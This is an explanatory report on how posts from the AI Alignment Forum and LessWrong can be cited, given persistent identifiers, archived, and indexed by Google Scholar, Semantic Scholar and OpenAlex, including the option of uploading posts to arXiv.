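# Indexing, persistent identifiers and archiving of alignment forum posts

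## What a citation to a forum post depends on

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the effort to make powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. Much of that work first appears as posts there or on LessWrong, its larger sister site, and some is never published in a journal or on arXiv, the preprint server that most machine learning researchers use. Other researchers still cite the posts. Whether a reader can follow such a citation in ten years depends on arrangements that journals and preprint servers made long ago, but that a forum's operators have to make themselves.

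### Two sites, one database

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the older site, in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. He had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and his writing drew many readers who cared about both reasoning and AI safety, according to LessWrong's FAQ. Activity had dropped sharply by 2015. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement.

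The Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened in March 2015. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (MIRI, 2015) presented the earlier forum as a place for technical discussion of problems on MIRI's own research agenda. The LessWrong team built the Alignment Forum for the whole field. According to the EA Forum, a beta version was announced on 10 July 2018 and the official launch was on 29 October 2018, the day MIRI (2018) also announced that the Alignment Forum had left beta.

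At launch, the AI Alignment Forum team explained that they had chosen an online forum over a journal because it promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. Two decades earlier, they said, they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. In the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the team listed immediate publication and easy sharing by link among the advantages, and hoped that the Forum would serve as "the archive and library of the field". By then, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. The FAQ contains no plan for routine library work such as assigning catalogue numbers and keeping deposit copies.

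The AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong share one codebase and one database. Every Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Forum only if an administrator or one of the Forum's 50 to 100 members promotes it. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts directly to the Forum. The Forum team promises them a decision within three days, and the post appears on LessWrong in the meantime. A citation to a Forum post therefore refers to a single stored text with at least two addresses.

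### Four things a citation needs

A reader must first be able to find the work, normally through a search engine or database that indexes it. The work also needs a persistent identifier, a name that keeps working when its web address changes. The text it identifies must stay as it was when the citing author read it. At least one copy must also survive if the original host closes.

Any of these can fail independently of the others. An archive may preserve a post for decades without any scholarly search engine covering it, and a working link may lead to text that its author rewrote last week. Journals and arXiv meet each of the four needs by a separate means, and a plain web page has a weaker substitute for each.

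| Need | Journal article | arXiv paper | Plain web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to find it | The publisher sends title, authors and date to a registration agency, from which databases collect them | arXiv distributes these details itself, and scholarly search engines cover it | General search engines; a scholarly one only if its software recognises the page as a scholarly work |
| A name that keeps working | A DOI | An arXiv number and a DOI | The web address |
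| A fixed text | The published version stands, and corrections normally appear as notices | Numbered versions, each of which stays readable | Whatever the site serves today |
| A surviving copy | Libraries, and preservation services such as CLOCKSS and Portico | arXiv's own store | The site's own backups, and any snapshot that an outside archive happened to take |

The journal column describes good practice, which not every journal follows. Small journals in particular may have no arrangement with a preservation service. arXiv's version system is the most useful comparison for forum posts, because arXiv also lets authors revise after publication. The bare arXiv number leads to the newest version of a paper. Adding "v1" or "v2" to the number cites a specific version, whose text stays the same when the paper is revised.

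The owner of a web page can narrow some of these gaps, for instance by adding metadata tags. These machine-readable lines state the title, author and date, and help Google Scholar recognise the page. A persistent identifier is harder to supply, because it depends on someone outside the site.

### How a DOI works

Rogue Scholar archives scholarly blogs, a case close to forum posts, and ensures that each archived post has a digital object identifier (DOI). *DOI registration* describes its procedure. One DOI in Rogue Scholar's documentation is 10.53731/6kfyy-nq280. The part before the slash is the prefix, which a registration agency assigns to a publisher or other member. The member chooses the suffix, which follows the slash. Rogue Scholar's suffixes consist of eight random characters and a two-digit checksum. In this example, the eight characters encode the number 227095303906, and the checksum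 is 80. Software can check the characters against the checksum and will usually detect a copying error.

A DOI doesn't work until someone registers it. If a blog has generated its own DOI for a post, Rogue Scholar reads the DOI, the post's title and other details from the blog's RSS feed, a machine-readable list of recent posts. It then registers the DOI with Crossref, one of the two agencies that handle these blogs (the other is DataCite). Crossref stores the details with the post's current web address, and databases can collect that record from Crossref without visiting the blog.

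When a reader clicks on the DOI, the browser goes first to a central resolver, a server that looks up the address stored for that DOI and redirects the browser to it. If the blog later moves to a new domain, whoever registered the DOI sends the agency the new address, and every citation that uses the DOI works again, including those in printed books. The agencies require their members to send these updates. The resolver cannot find a moved page by itself, so if a member doesn't send the new address, the DOI breaks as an ordinary link would.

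A DOI's registration agency stores a description of the work and its address, but no copy of the text. If the blog's server shuts down permanently and nobody kept a copy, the DOI leads to an error page, although the agency's record still shows that a work with that title existed. An author can also rewrite a page without changing its DOI. This is why Rogue Scholar archives posts as well as registering them, and why journals arrange separately for preservation services to keep copies. If a publisher closes, the agency can redirect the publisher's DOIs to the preserved copies.

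### The address of one post

Forum posts have no DOI by default. Instead, each has an ID in its web address. "Your posts should be on arXiv", a post from August 2022, urged alignment researchers to upload suitable posts to the preprint server. Its address consists of the site's domain, the word "posts", an ID of 17 letters and digits, and the title in lower case with hyphens (your-posts-should-be-on-arxiv).

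A link to a forum post depends on the post's ID. LessWrong's 2026 documentation for programmers gives a route that fetches a post by ID alone, whereas the routes for users and topic tags use readable names. The title at the end of a post's address is there for human readers, and the address opens without it. For example, the Forum's launch FAQ opens on both the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong under the same ID with no title attached. Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* also opens without its title on GreaterWrong, a separately run mirror of LessWrong. "Your posts should be on arXiv" is available on all three sites, and its ID should be enough there too, since it is in the same database. An author can therefore retitle a post without breaking links to it, but a reader whose citation gives the title without the ID has to search for the post.

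The choice of domain affects the discussion under a post much more than the post itself. The Alignment Forum shows 23 comments on "Your posts should be on arXiv", while GreaterWrong's version of the LessWrong post list for the month it was posted shows 45. This is probably because comments by non-members appear on the Forum only if a member promotes them. The LessWrong address is therefore safer for citing a comment.

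The ID resembles the suffix of a Rogue Scholar DOI in that both are random strings. LessWrong probably inherited its ID format from Meteor, a framework for building web applications. LessWrong's code on GitHub derives from Vulcan, a toolkit that uses Meteor, and Meteor's *random* documentation describes a function that produces IDs of 17 characters by default, such as Jjwjg6gouWLXhMGKW. LessWrong's IDs are the same length, which is good evidence that they came from Meteor, but not proof. Meteor's developers call such an ID "likely to be unique in the whole world".

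A persistent identifier needs a record outside the site that gives the work's current location, and someone responsible for keeping that record up to date. A forum post's ID has neither. It is unique, as any long enough random string is, but it only identifies an entry in LessWrong's database. The same ID works on the Alignment Forum, which shares that database, and on GreaterWrong, which takes its posts from LessWrong. All three addresses therefore depend on the same database and the people who maintain it.

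Forums change their software. In 2017 the LessWrong team replaced the site's original code, which was adapted from Reddit's and had become hard to maintain, with a new codebase called Forum Magnum. The EA Forum also adopted Forum Magnum and is now leaving it. Etherington (2026) explained in *EA Forum Update* that the old code was expensive to host and slow to fix, and that less than one full-time engineer now maintained the site.

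Each time a forum moves, the maintainers have to carry the old IDs across or set up redirects, and if they do neither, every existing citation breaks. They may well do this carefully. A DOI also needs maintenance, because someone has to report the new address, but one update at the registration agency fixes every citation that uses the DOI, even if the old domain has gone. Links built on a forum ID can be fixed only at the old domain, by whoever controls it at the time.

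### A reference entry for the post

Writers have mostly had to write their own citations to forum posts. In January 2023, *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* pointed out that academic authors had no easy support for citing either site, whereas MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, offered it. In 2024, a dissertation writer asked for advice in *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, and one reply suggested citing it as a blog, a category in the reference manager Zotero. The further-reading list in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry gives the author, year, title, site and day for a Forum post. That format is sound, but a citation to a forum post needs a little more information.

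A citation should give the author's name as it appears on the page. LessWrong lists the author of the arXiv post as JanB and the time of posting as 10:35 UTC on 25 August 2022. One commenter uses a fuller name, JanBrauner, but a reader matching the citation to the page will look for JanB. The citation should also include the full URL, with the ID intact and its capitalization unchanged.

A citation to a forum post also depends on the date of reading, because the text of this post has changed since it first appeared. It now quotes advice from its own comment section, which must have been added after publication. An early commenter quoted the sentence on how little work a submission takes as beginning "It can be as easy as creating a pdf". That sentence now begins "Sometimes, I think", a more cautious claim that the author evidently adopted after hearing that arXiv had rejected such a PDF.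 LessWrong stores earlier revisions, but an ordinary link leads to the current one, so later readers need the date of reading to identify the version the citing author read.

With these additions the entry runs as follows, the italics marking what the citing author fills in:

> JanB (25 August 2022). "Your posts should be on arXiv". Blog post, LessWrong; also on the AI Alignment Forum. *Full address, including the 17-character ID.* Read on *day, month and year*.

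## Google Scholar and forum posts

Google Scholar is a free search engine for academic literature, where many researchers start looking for earlier work. It covers papers, theses, preprints and technical reports, and shows how many other works cite each one. Its software collects web pages and tries to recognise the scholarly ones, so whether Google Scholar includes a forum post depends largely on how the forum builds its pages.

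### How a page enters Scholar

Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* describes a crawler that follows links from page to page and fetches each article. Google recommends that every article be at most ten plain links from the homepage, and that a site with thousands of papers list them by date. Navigation that depends on JavaScript makes articles hard for the crawler to find. Anyone who arrives from the search results must see the full text or the complete abstract without signing in, clicking or scrolling. The crawler returns from time to time, and an article it can no longer fetch may drop out of the index.

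A parser then extracts each article's title, authors, date and references. Metadata tags, normally `citation_title`, `citation_author` and `citation_publication_date`, are the most reliable way to supply the title, authors and date. The tags must give the title, the full name of at least the first author, and at least the year. If any of these is missing, Scholar processes the page as if it had no tags.

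On a page without tags, the parser relies on the layout. The title must be the largest text at the top. The authors' names go directly above or below it, in type smaller than the title but larger than the body text. An unpublished work needs its full date on a separate line. With or without tags, the references belong under a heading such as "References" or "Bibliography", as a numbered list of formal citations. Google Scholar says that its parser can misread such loose formats, and that a mistake can keep a paper out of the index.

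Google also requires the site as a whole to consist "primarily of scholarly articles". Drafts, preprints and technical reports qualify, but news, magazine articles, book reviews and editorials do not.

Google states that it makes no exceptions to these guidelines, but its software may be less strict. In *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, the software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus compared the tags that publishers use and found many pages in Scholar that had no abstract. He concluded that the official guidelines do not seem to match what Google has built. Following them can therefore help a page, but they are a less reliable guide to which pages Scholar will refuse.

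### A forum post against the rules

Forum posts meet the conditions on access. Anyone can read a LessWrong or Alignment Forum post without an account, and each post has its own address. Google's ordinary search engine finds LessWrong posts without trouble, even though the site builds its pages with React, a JavaScript library that could in theory make them harder to crawl. Scholar's crawler works in much the same way, so it should be able to crawl them too.

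Author names are a bigger problem, because Google asks for a full name and many forum users write under a username. If the author tag for "Your posts should be on arXiv" said JanB, the parser would probably accept it, since it has no obvious way to tell a username from an unusual name. But when a paper cites the same post under the name Jan Brauner, Google Scholar has to match that reference to its record of the post, and Google warns that a work may rank lower when its details do not match the references to it.

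If the page has no tags, the parser also has to find the author by type size. Google's layout rules suit the first page of a paper much better than a forum page, which usually shows the author's username in small type near the date and comment count, with many other usernames further down.

Most forum posts also lack a reference list and cite other work through hyperlinks in the text. Google's guidelines describe only references in a list of formal citations, so by those rules a post that links to ten papers gives none of them a citation. Much of the discussion on the Alignment Forum consists of posts that build on earlier posts, and links between them wouldn't count either, so a post could have a hundred links from later posts and a citation count of zero.

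Some publishing software also uses tags for references. Quarto's *Creating Citeable Articles* explains that the program, which turns documents into web pages, adds a `citation_reference` tag for every entry in a document's bibliography. A forum could do something similar with links, but its software would first have to work out the author, title and date of each linked page. Google's guidelines do not list this tag either, so the effort might achieve nothing in Scholar.

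The rule that a site must consist primarily of scholarly articles affects the two forums differently. LessWrong hardly fits that description, since it also carries fiction, meetup announcements and essays on reasoning. The Alignment Forum fits it much better, so a post that is on both sites has a stronger case for inclusion at its Alignment Forum address.

These duplicate addresses don't necessarily split a post's citations. According to Monperrus, Scholar treats very similar texts on different domains as versions of one work. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* says that Scholar collects the citations to all versions of a work, which can considerably raise the work's position in the search results.

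An author can also get a post into Google Scholar without relying on the forum's software. Google advises individuals to put a PDF on a personal website and link to it from a page of publications. The PDF needs a large title, the authors' names on the next line and a bibliography at the end. Google says its crawler should normally find such a file within several weeks. Uploading the post to arXiv, which Scholar covers, also works and doesn't require a website.

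### The EA Forum posts of November 2022

In November 2022, Slattery (2022) reported in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts* that posts from the forum had appeared in a Scholar search for behavioural science research. Scholar had the titles wrong, and Slattery could not tell whether it was indexing every post or only some. One commenter had never seen a website indexed like this, but another replied that Alignment Forum posts had been visible in Scholar for some time. A third found similar results by searching for "alignment forum" but nothing for "less wrong". The latter search is weak evidence that LessWrong posts were missing, because the phrase is common enough elsewhere that other results could crowd them out.

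Two commenters offered explanations. DAOMaxi, who had worked in search engine optimisation for more than ten years, thought that Google's software had recognised some posts as scholarly and, because those posts had no citation tags, had guessed their titles from the pages' code. Alexander Herwix, posting as alexherwix, suggested that academics, himself included, had cited EA Forum posts in their papers and that Google had followed the citations.

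The wrong titles suggest that the parser had read the pages. Papers generally give the titles of the works they cite correctly, so records built from citations alone should have had the right ones. Citations could still explain why Scholar included these posts and not others. Nobody in the thread tested Herwix's explanation by checking whether papers had cited each of the listed posts.

DAOMaxi also searched Scholar for everything on the EA Forum's domain, using the "site:" operator, and got about 48 results. Google Scholar advises against using such totals to measure coverage, because the operator searches only the primary version of each work and Google usually estimates the total from a small part of its index. The search therefore misses a post if Scholar treats a copy elsewhere as the primary version. This could be a severe problem for LessWrong, since Scholar might choose the Alignment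 Forum's copy of a post instead.

Misread titles can also reduce the number of posts Scholar lists, because it often treats documents with the same title as duplicates. If its parser mistakes a website's name for the title of every article there, many of the articles may not appear at all. This mistake would explain both the wrong titles and the low total for the EA Forum, though the thread contains no evidence that it happened. Given the figure of 48, Scholar probably held at least a few dozen EA Forum posts, but the figure is not enough to estimate what share of the forum's posts it indexed.

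JP Addison, a developer of the EA Forum, said in the thread on 12 November that he was thinking about adding the tags. Most of the Forum's content was not academic, and he worried that Google would treat tags on every post as spam. Choosing the posts by hand would be tedious and probably miss many academic ones. He also pointed out that many users, including him, did not post under their real names.

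DAOMaxi recommended tagging everything and letting Google decide what to ignore. Addison was willing to deploy the code on that advice, but asked how well founded it was. In the last reply of the exchange, on 14 November, DAOMaxi claimed more than 90% confidence based on professional experience, but acknowledged that only Google knows how its software works.

It is unclear whether Addison deployed the tags. A developer commenting under *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry* said that LessWrong and the EA Forum began sharing a codebase in 2021, so LessWrong could have adopted any tags that Addison wrote. But LessWrong users discussing citation in January 2023, and again in a later thread, treated Scholar tags as something the team had yet to add. Either LessWrong had no such tags or its users did not know about them, and neither possibility shows whether the EA Forum had them. Anyone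 can check a given post by searching the page's source code for `citation_title`.

### The tags on gwern.net

In the January 2023 thread on citing LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said it would be easy to add a button that produced a reference in BibTeX, the bibliography format most machine learning researchers use. Getting Google Scholar to crawl the posts would be hard, but it would let tools built on citation data work for them too. Nanda thought the button would be mildly useful, and much less so without the indexing.

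His ranking makes sense because indexing helps people who do not read the forum find the post, while a button saves a little typing for someone who has already decided to cite it. LessWrong users have still kept asking for a button.

Nanda did not know how to get a site into Scholar. Gwern Branwen, who publishes long research essays on his website, gwern.net, replied that a small set of tags had been enough for him. He had copied them from the websites of the scientist Michael Nielsen, which he knew were in Scholar, and was not sure which tags were necessary. Most of the tags that Google does not list have other uses, such as link previews on social networks.

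| Tag on gwern.net | What it supplies | In Google's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| `citation_title` | The title of the essay | Yes, required |
| `citation_author` | The author's name | Yes, required |
| `citation_publication_date` | The date, which gwern.net takes from the page's creation | Yes, required |
| `citation_fulltext_html_url` | The address of the full text | No |
| `citation_fulltext_world_readable` | A marker, with no content, that anyone may read the full text | No |
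| `og:title`, `twitter:title` | The title again, for link previews | No |
| `og:site`, `og:type`, `og:url` | The site's name, the type of page and its address, for link previews | No |

The three required tags probably accounted for most of the effect. Google's support staff told Monperrus that tags not listed in the guidelines, including the one for the address of the full text, have no defined effect. Scholar gave similar advice to cgilson, the owner of a new academic blog with many contributors, which is more like a forum than Branwen's site is. In *How can I add meta-tags to individual posts to help Google Scholar*, cgilson reported being told that posts needed tags for title, author and date, and that nothing else would be effective.

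Google Scholar indexed Branwen's essays even though his list of tags doesn't include one for the address of a PDF. This is evidence against the disputed claim, repeated by Monperrus, that Scholar ignores tagged pages without that tag.

Adding the tags would solve a forum's parsing problem but would not settle which posts should have them. A similar question came up on a research forum for Ethereum, a blockchain platform. In Mirror's *Promoting Ethereum Research to facilitate interdisciplinary collaboration and academic user engagement*, one participant who had studied Scholar's requirements doubted that the forum could easily meet them and questioned whether indexing every post would be worthwhile.

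LessWrong users have also disagreed about which posts to tag. *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform* suggested tagging only curated posts, the small selection that LessWrong's moderators recommend. One reply favored tagging everything, arguing that Scholar already indexes hundreds of millions of items and LessWrong would add only about 100,000.

The main issue is Google's condition about what a site mainly contains, rather than capacity. Addison's caution in 2022 was therefore reasonable, although Scholar lists EA Forum posts, which suggests that Google applies the condition loosely. LessWrong could compromise by tagging only the posts that are also on the Alignment Forum, since people who know the field have already chosen those.

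Usernames would still be awkward. A participant in Yalvacer's thread proposed telling authors that others are more likely to cite them if they use their real names as usernames. This would be free, but it would not help with older posts whose authors have left or prefer to stay pseudonymous.

### Entries for works that Scholar has not found

A post can have a record in Google Scholar even if the crawler has never fetched it. Some search results are labelled [CITATION] and have no link. Google Scholar's *Search Help* defines these as works that other scholarly articles refer to but that Google has not found online. Users can hide them by unticking "include citations".

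These entries depend on the reference lists of the citing papers. If a paper's list gives the author, title and date of a forum post, Scholar can create an entry for it. A bare hyperlink in the body of the paper gives the parser very little information. A full reference therefore helps readers and may also be the only way an unindexed post gets a record.

Records that Scholar builds from references also repeat any inconsistencies in them. If one paper cites a post under the author's username and another cites it under their real name, Scholar may treat the references as different works and split the citations between two entries. Branwen has this problem even though his site is tagged and he uses a single name, and he occasionally merges duplicate records of his essays.

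An author who deletes a forum post should expect any [CITATION] entry for it to stay in Google Scholar. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Scholar Citations Cannot Be Removed* (2008) reports that a webmaster asked how to remove the entry for a page he had already taken down. Susan Moskwa, a Google employee, replied that it was impossible. She explained that Scholar creates an entry basically whenever it learns that an item exists.

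There appears to be no published list of alignment posts with these entries. To check a particular post, a reader can search Scholar for its exact title in quotation marks, with the "include citations" box ticked.

### How to measure coverage

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts appear in Google Scholar in 2025 or 2026. The reports from November 2022 are anecdotes about a few searches, and Scholar may have changed its treatment of forums since. Scholar offers no bulk access to its records and blocks programs that download large numbers of results, so a researcher has to do most of the measuring by hand.

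To check a site's coverage, Google recommends searching for the titles of several dozen of its papers and counting how many appear. For the Alignment Forum, this would mean drawing perhaps 50 posts at random from the full list and searching for each title in quotation marks. If Scholar had 10 of the 50, the true share would probably lie between 11% and 33%. That range is wide, but narrow enough to tell whether Scholar covers most of the Forum or only a small part.

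A [CITATION] entry shows only that a paper has cited the post, so these entries need to be counted separately from results where Scholar has indexed the page itself. Some posts also exist as arXiv papers under the same title, and a search may find only the paper. The "All versions" link under a result shows whether Scholar has also indexed the forum's copy.

Wrong titles are the hardest to deal with because a title search will miss records like the one Slattery found. To find them, Google Scholar suggests running a "site:" search and checking the titles and authors on the tenth page of results or later. If a site has too few results to fill ten pages and most of the titles are wrong, the parser is probably at fault. By that test, the EA Forum had a parsing problem in 2022. If its developers added tags to fix it, the corrections would have appeared slowly, since Scholar usually takes six to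 nine months to update an existing record and can take several years on very large sites.

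## Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex

Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are free databases of research. Unlike Google Scholar, both have fairly detailed public documentation of how their records are built, and anyone can download their data. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, launched Semantic Scholar in 2015. OpenAlex started from the final data of the Microsoft Academic Graph, a similar database that Microsoft closed in 2021, and now lists more than 320 million works. Many other search tools and research statistics draw on these two databases, so a post missing from both will often be missing elsewhere too.

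### How Semantic Scholar builds its records

*The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades et al., 2023) describes the software that assembles the database. The software collects data from more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers that have signed agreements, and the institute's web crawler. A source usually supplies a paper's title, authors, venue and date, often with a link to a PDF. In January 2023, Semantic Scholar held 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citations between them.

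To find those citations, the software has to read the PDFs. It first works out the words and their order from the file's instructions for placing characters on the page. One model then marks areas such as tables and paragraphs on an image of each page, and another labels stretches of text as title, author, heading or bibliography entry. Finally, the software splits each bibliography entry into its parts. Kinney and colleagues acknowledge that this process makes mistakes because a PDF describes how a page should look in print and contains little about its structure.

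Semantic Scholar often receives the same paper from several sources, sometimes under slightly different titles. It groups records with similar titles, and a trained model predicts whether each pair in a group is the same paper by comparing titles, abstracts, authors and venues. In the training data, pairs with the same DOI or PDF counted as matches, and pairs with similar titles but different DOIs or PDFs counted as mismatches.

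Semantic Scholar matches a bibliography entry to a paper by comparing the entry's title and authors with those of papers already in its database, allowing for small differences in wording. Kinney and colleagues do not explain what happens to an entry that matches nothing. Semantic Scholar may create a bare record from it, as Google Scholar does with its [CITATION] entries. Some Semantic Scholar pages have little more than a title and no link to a paper, but the documentation does not cover where they come from.

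A forum post will probably fail at the first stage, when Semantic Scholar collects papers. Its *Librarian Resources* lists large publishers and archives as content partners, including Springer Nature, IEEE and arXiv. A post would therefore have to come in through the crawler, which looks for PDFs. According to Semantic Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions* (July 2023 copy), the system may reject a PDF that does not look like an academic paper, and the crawler has difficulty with sites that depend on JavaScript. Staff also cannot add non-academic papers or papers without a public PDF, which rules out a LessWrong post because it is a web page.

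An author can add a forum post to Semantic Scholar by converting it to a PDF and submitting a link. The submission form is on the author's Semantic Scholar page, which exists only if the database already includes something by that author. Anyone else can send a link to the staff, who ask for two weeks to process it and don't guarantee that they will add the post.

Semantic Scholar has also shown blog and news articles on the pages of the papers they discuss, alongside videos and code. Appearing there does not give a post its own record, so the post gains no citation count or entry in its author's list of works.

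### What OpenAlex accepts

OpenAlex is much less selective. It deliberately sets no quality bar, and its criteria are "more like arXiv than Web of Science", according to its *Sources Overview*. Web of Science and Scopus, the main subscription databases, each had around 84 million records in Kinney and colleagues' comparison. OpenAlex describes the Web of Science Core Collection as a selective journal list, so a forum has no obvious place in it.

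OpenAlex's rule for individual records is just as permissive. According to its *Works Overview*, OpenAlex adds an incoming record to an existing work or creates a new one, and discards the record only if it has neither a persistent identifier nor a usable title. Every forum post has a title, so the difficulty is getting a record of the post to OpenAlex.

A DOI solves that problem. OpenAlex's *Getting indexed* tells journals to register DOIs with Crossref or DataCite, after which their articles arrive without a separate submission. The same should apply to blog posts for which Rogue Scholar registers DOIs. Evidence from journals suggests this route is reliable. *On the Open Road to Universal Indexing* examined 47,625 active journals that run on Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. OpenAlex had at least one article from 71% of them and from 97% of those that used Crossref DOIs.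 These figures do not show what share of each journal's articles OpenAlex had.

A work without a DOI can still enter OpenAlex through a repository, an online archive such as one run by a university. OpenAlex's *Repositories* says that OpenAlex visits about 5,000 addresses daily where repositories list their holdings in a standard format called OAI-PMH. If a listed item matches no known work, OpenAlex creates a new one. LessWrong does not appear to offer such a list. If its developers built one and OpenAlex agreed to collect it, the first visit would add the whole back catalogue, including posts whose authors left years ago. This would be more useful than asking authors to act individually. As with tags for Google Scholar, the developers could limit the list to Alignment Forum posts.

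Some older posts may already be in OpenAlex by another route. The Microsoft Academic Graph relied heavily on web scraping, and OpenAlex inherited its records. OpenAlex also stated in an earlier version of its help pages that a record could be "publicly available information on the internet". It has not documented whether either route brought in forum posts.

| What the author has | Semantic Scholar | OpenAlex |
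|---|---|---|
| A forum post only | No documented route without a PDF | No documented current route |
| A PDF on a personal website | The crawler may find it, or the author can submit a link | No documented route for a PDF that no other source lists |
| A post with a Crossref DOI | Crossref is a source, but the treatment of blog posts is undocumented | Should enter automatically |
| A post with a DataCite DOI | Undocumented | Should enter automatically |
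| A version on arXiv | Enters from arXiv | Enters from arXiv |

OpenAlex's *Work types* lists no category for blog or forum posts, so posts that do enter the index fit its labels poorly. A "preprint" must have a preprint repository as its main location, and a "report" comes from an institution, agency or company. That leaves "other", which also holds news items and obituaries. OpenAlex largely takes a work's type from whoever supplied the record, and it acknowledges on its blog that Crossref, DataCite and repositories classify works differently. Two similar posts could therefore get different labels, and a researcher who searches only for articles and preprints could miss one or both.

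### A paper that cites a post

One example is the citation of *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 Alignment Forum post in which nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers and converts the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so that researchers can watch the prediction develop. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found the method unreliable on some models and developed a more accurate version in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Their paper is on arXiv and cites the post as "(nostalgebraist, 2020)".

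When Semantic Scholar processes such a paper, it should link that mention to the matching bibliography entry and split the entry into fields. A typical entry for the post would yield the author "nostalgebraist", the title "interpreting GPT: the logit lens", the year and perhaps a web address. The software may parse the author's name incorrectly because it is a single lower-case word, but the title is distinctive enough that this shouldn't matter much if Semantic Scholar has a record of the post. If it has no record, it can't match the entry even when every field is parsed correctly.

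OpenAlex takes a paper's reference list from whoever supplied the record and can also extract references from an open PDF. It looks for a DOI in each reference and, if there is none, tries to match the title and other details. OpenAlex's *Citations* states that OpenAlex drops a reference if the cited work is not in its database. If a paper cites a forum post that OpenAlex lacks, anyone studying the field with OpenAlex data would not see that citation.

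Fatcat, a catalogue of research publications, shows that a database can keep references it can't match. Its design notes, *reference graph*, call for displaying them in readable form where possible. Readers can then at least see that the paper cited something, even though the cited work has no page of its own.

A post without a record has no citation count, however often it is cited. Its author's profile is also incomplete, since both databases build profiles from the works they hold. Semantic Scholar shows an h-index, the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* works with at least *h* citations each. If a researcher has written one arXiv paper and five forum posts, each cited by ten papers, their h-index would be 6 with records for all six works, but only 1 if Semantic Scholar has a record of just the arXiv paper. Semantic Scholar advises against using the h-index to compare or assess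 researchers, but hiring and grant committees may still look at it.

Indexing the post would not fully solve this for an author who uses a pseudonym. Both databases group works by author largely by comparing names, along with clues such as co-authors, and nothing in the name "nostalgebraist" points to a profile under a legal name. On Semantic Scholar, the owner of an author page can ask to replace a paper's listed author with themselves, which also makes the connection public.

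### If the citation were to arXiv

If nostalgebraist had also posted the logit lens on arXiv and Belrose and colleagues had cited that version, both databases would have had a work to match, because they collect records from arXiv. The citation would then have counted towards the paper and its author's profile. Parsing the reference would have been almost the same, since it would still contain an author, a title and a year.

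An arXiv reference can also include an identifier. The ready-made reference for Belrose and colleagues' own paper gives its arXiv number, 2303.08112, but not its DOI, which is the same number with "10.48550/arXiv." in front. OpenAlex might therefore have to rely on the title and authors, which it considers less reliable. Authors who cite an arXiv paper can avoid this by adding the DOI.

Both databases can match references by their text, so a citation to a forum post may also be counted for its arXiv version if the two have the same title. A match is less likely if the reference gives a username and arXiv gives a full name, and it would probably fail if the titles differ. Keeping the title is a sensible precaution for anyone who moves a post to arXiv, although there seem to be no published tests of how often it works.

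### Checking what the databases hold

A web search for "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" finds no Semantic Scholar page for the post. This is only weak evidence that no record exists, since general search engines do not list every Semantic Scholar page. An OpenAlex search for the title should use the setting `corpus=all`, because ordinary searches leave out a separate collection of repository records that matched no known work. OpenAlex put these records there when it rebuilt its system in November 2025.

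Neither Semantic Scholar nor OpenAlex appears to have published a count of the LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts it indexes. Outsiders could count them much more easily than in Google Scholar, which blocks bulk downloads. Semantic Scholar releases a copy of its data every month, and OpenAlex offers its whole database for download. A researcher could search OpenAlex's copy for works with a URL on either forum, then look up a sample of post titles in both databases to find records that lack the URL.

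Knowing how many citations the databases miss would be just as useful. *S2ORC* (2019) introduced a machine-readable collection of research papers with each bibliography entry marked. The Semantic Scholar team has kept expanding it, and by January 2023 it included about 810,000 computer science papers. Searching those bibliographies for the two forums' names would show how often papers cite their posts, and comparing the results with Semantic Scholar's citation data would show how many of those references Semantic Scholar failed to link. The count would still miss papers that mention a post only through a hyperlink in the text.

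## Putting forum posts on arXiv

An author can avoid most of these indexing problems by turning a post into a paper and uploading it to arXiv, as JanB recommended in 2022 in "Your posts should be on arXiv". Several commenters on that post had tried this, with very mixed results. arXiv has since become harder for new authors to use.

### The case for uploading

JanB gave three main reasons for putting forum posts on arXiv. People searching Google Scholar would find the work, and newsletters and tools that list new arXiv papers would bring it more readers. The paper would also build up a visible citation count, which JanB expected to attract more citations because people are more likely to read a paper that others have already cited.

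A former research consultant supported the first point from experience. When summarizing evidence for decision makers in industry and government, the consultant had almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and the publication repositories did not index. A forum post could therefore answer a government's question exactly and still never reach it.

JanB also mentioned credibility, since a machine learning paper or a Wikipedia article can cite arXiv with less risk of objections than a forum. JanB was less sure about priority, but worried that someone could build a little on a forum post and then claim the whole idea, on the grounds that forum posts don't count.

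arXiv gives weak protection against that if the author uploads late. Its help page *Availability of submissions* explains that arXiv cannot back-date an identifier, so the number shows the month in which the paper was announced. Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, one of JanB's examples, reached arXiv more than a year after he first published it. Authors in that position should give the date and address of the original in the paper, since the original is their evidence of priority.

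JanB thought that most LessWrong posts should stay where they were. The candidates for arXiv were substantial pieces such as Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines and Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*.

### Objections

One commenter thought an arXiv copy would add little except status. The commenter said that searches on AI safety topics already bring up LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that a PDF is less convenient to search and browse than a web page. This fairly describes how forum readers find things, but the consultant's readers never started from a general web search. JanB had already said that uploading was most useful when a post's intended audience was wider than LessWrong's.

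Another commenter pointed out that some authors avoid publicity for their reports because they don't want to speed up AI development. A third commenter thought this concern was negligible. Authors who worry about this should decide before uploading, because arXiv almost never removes a paper.

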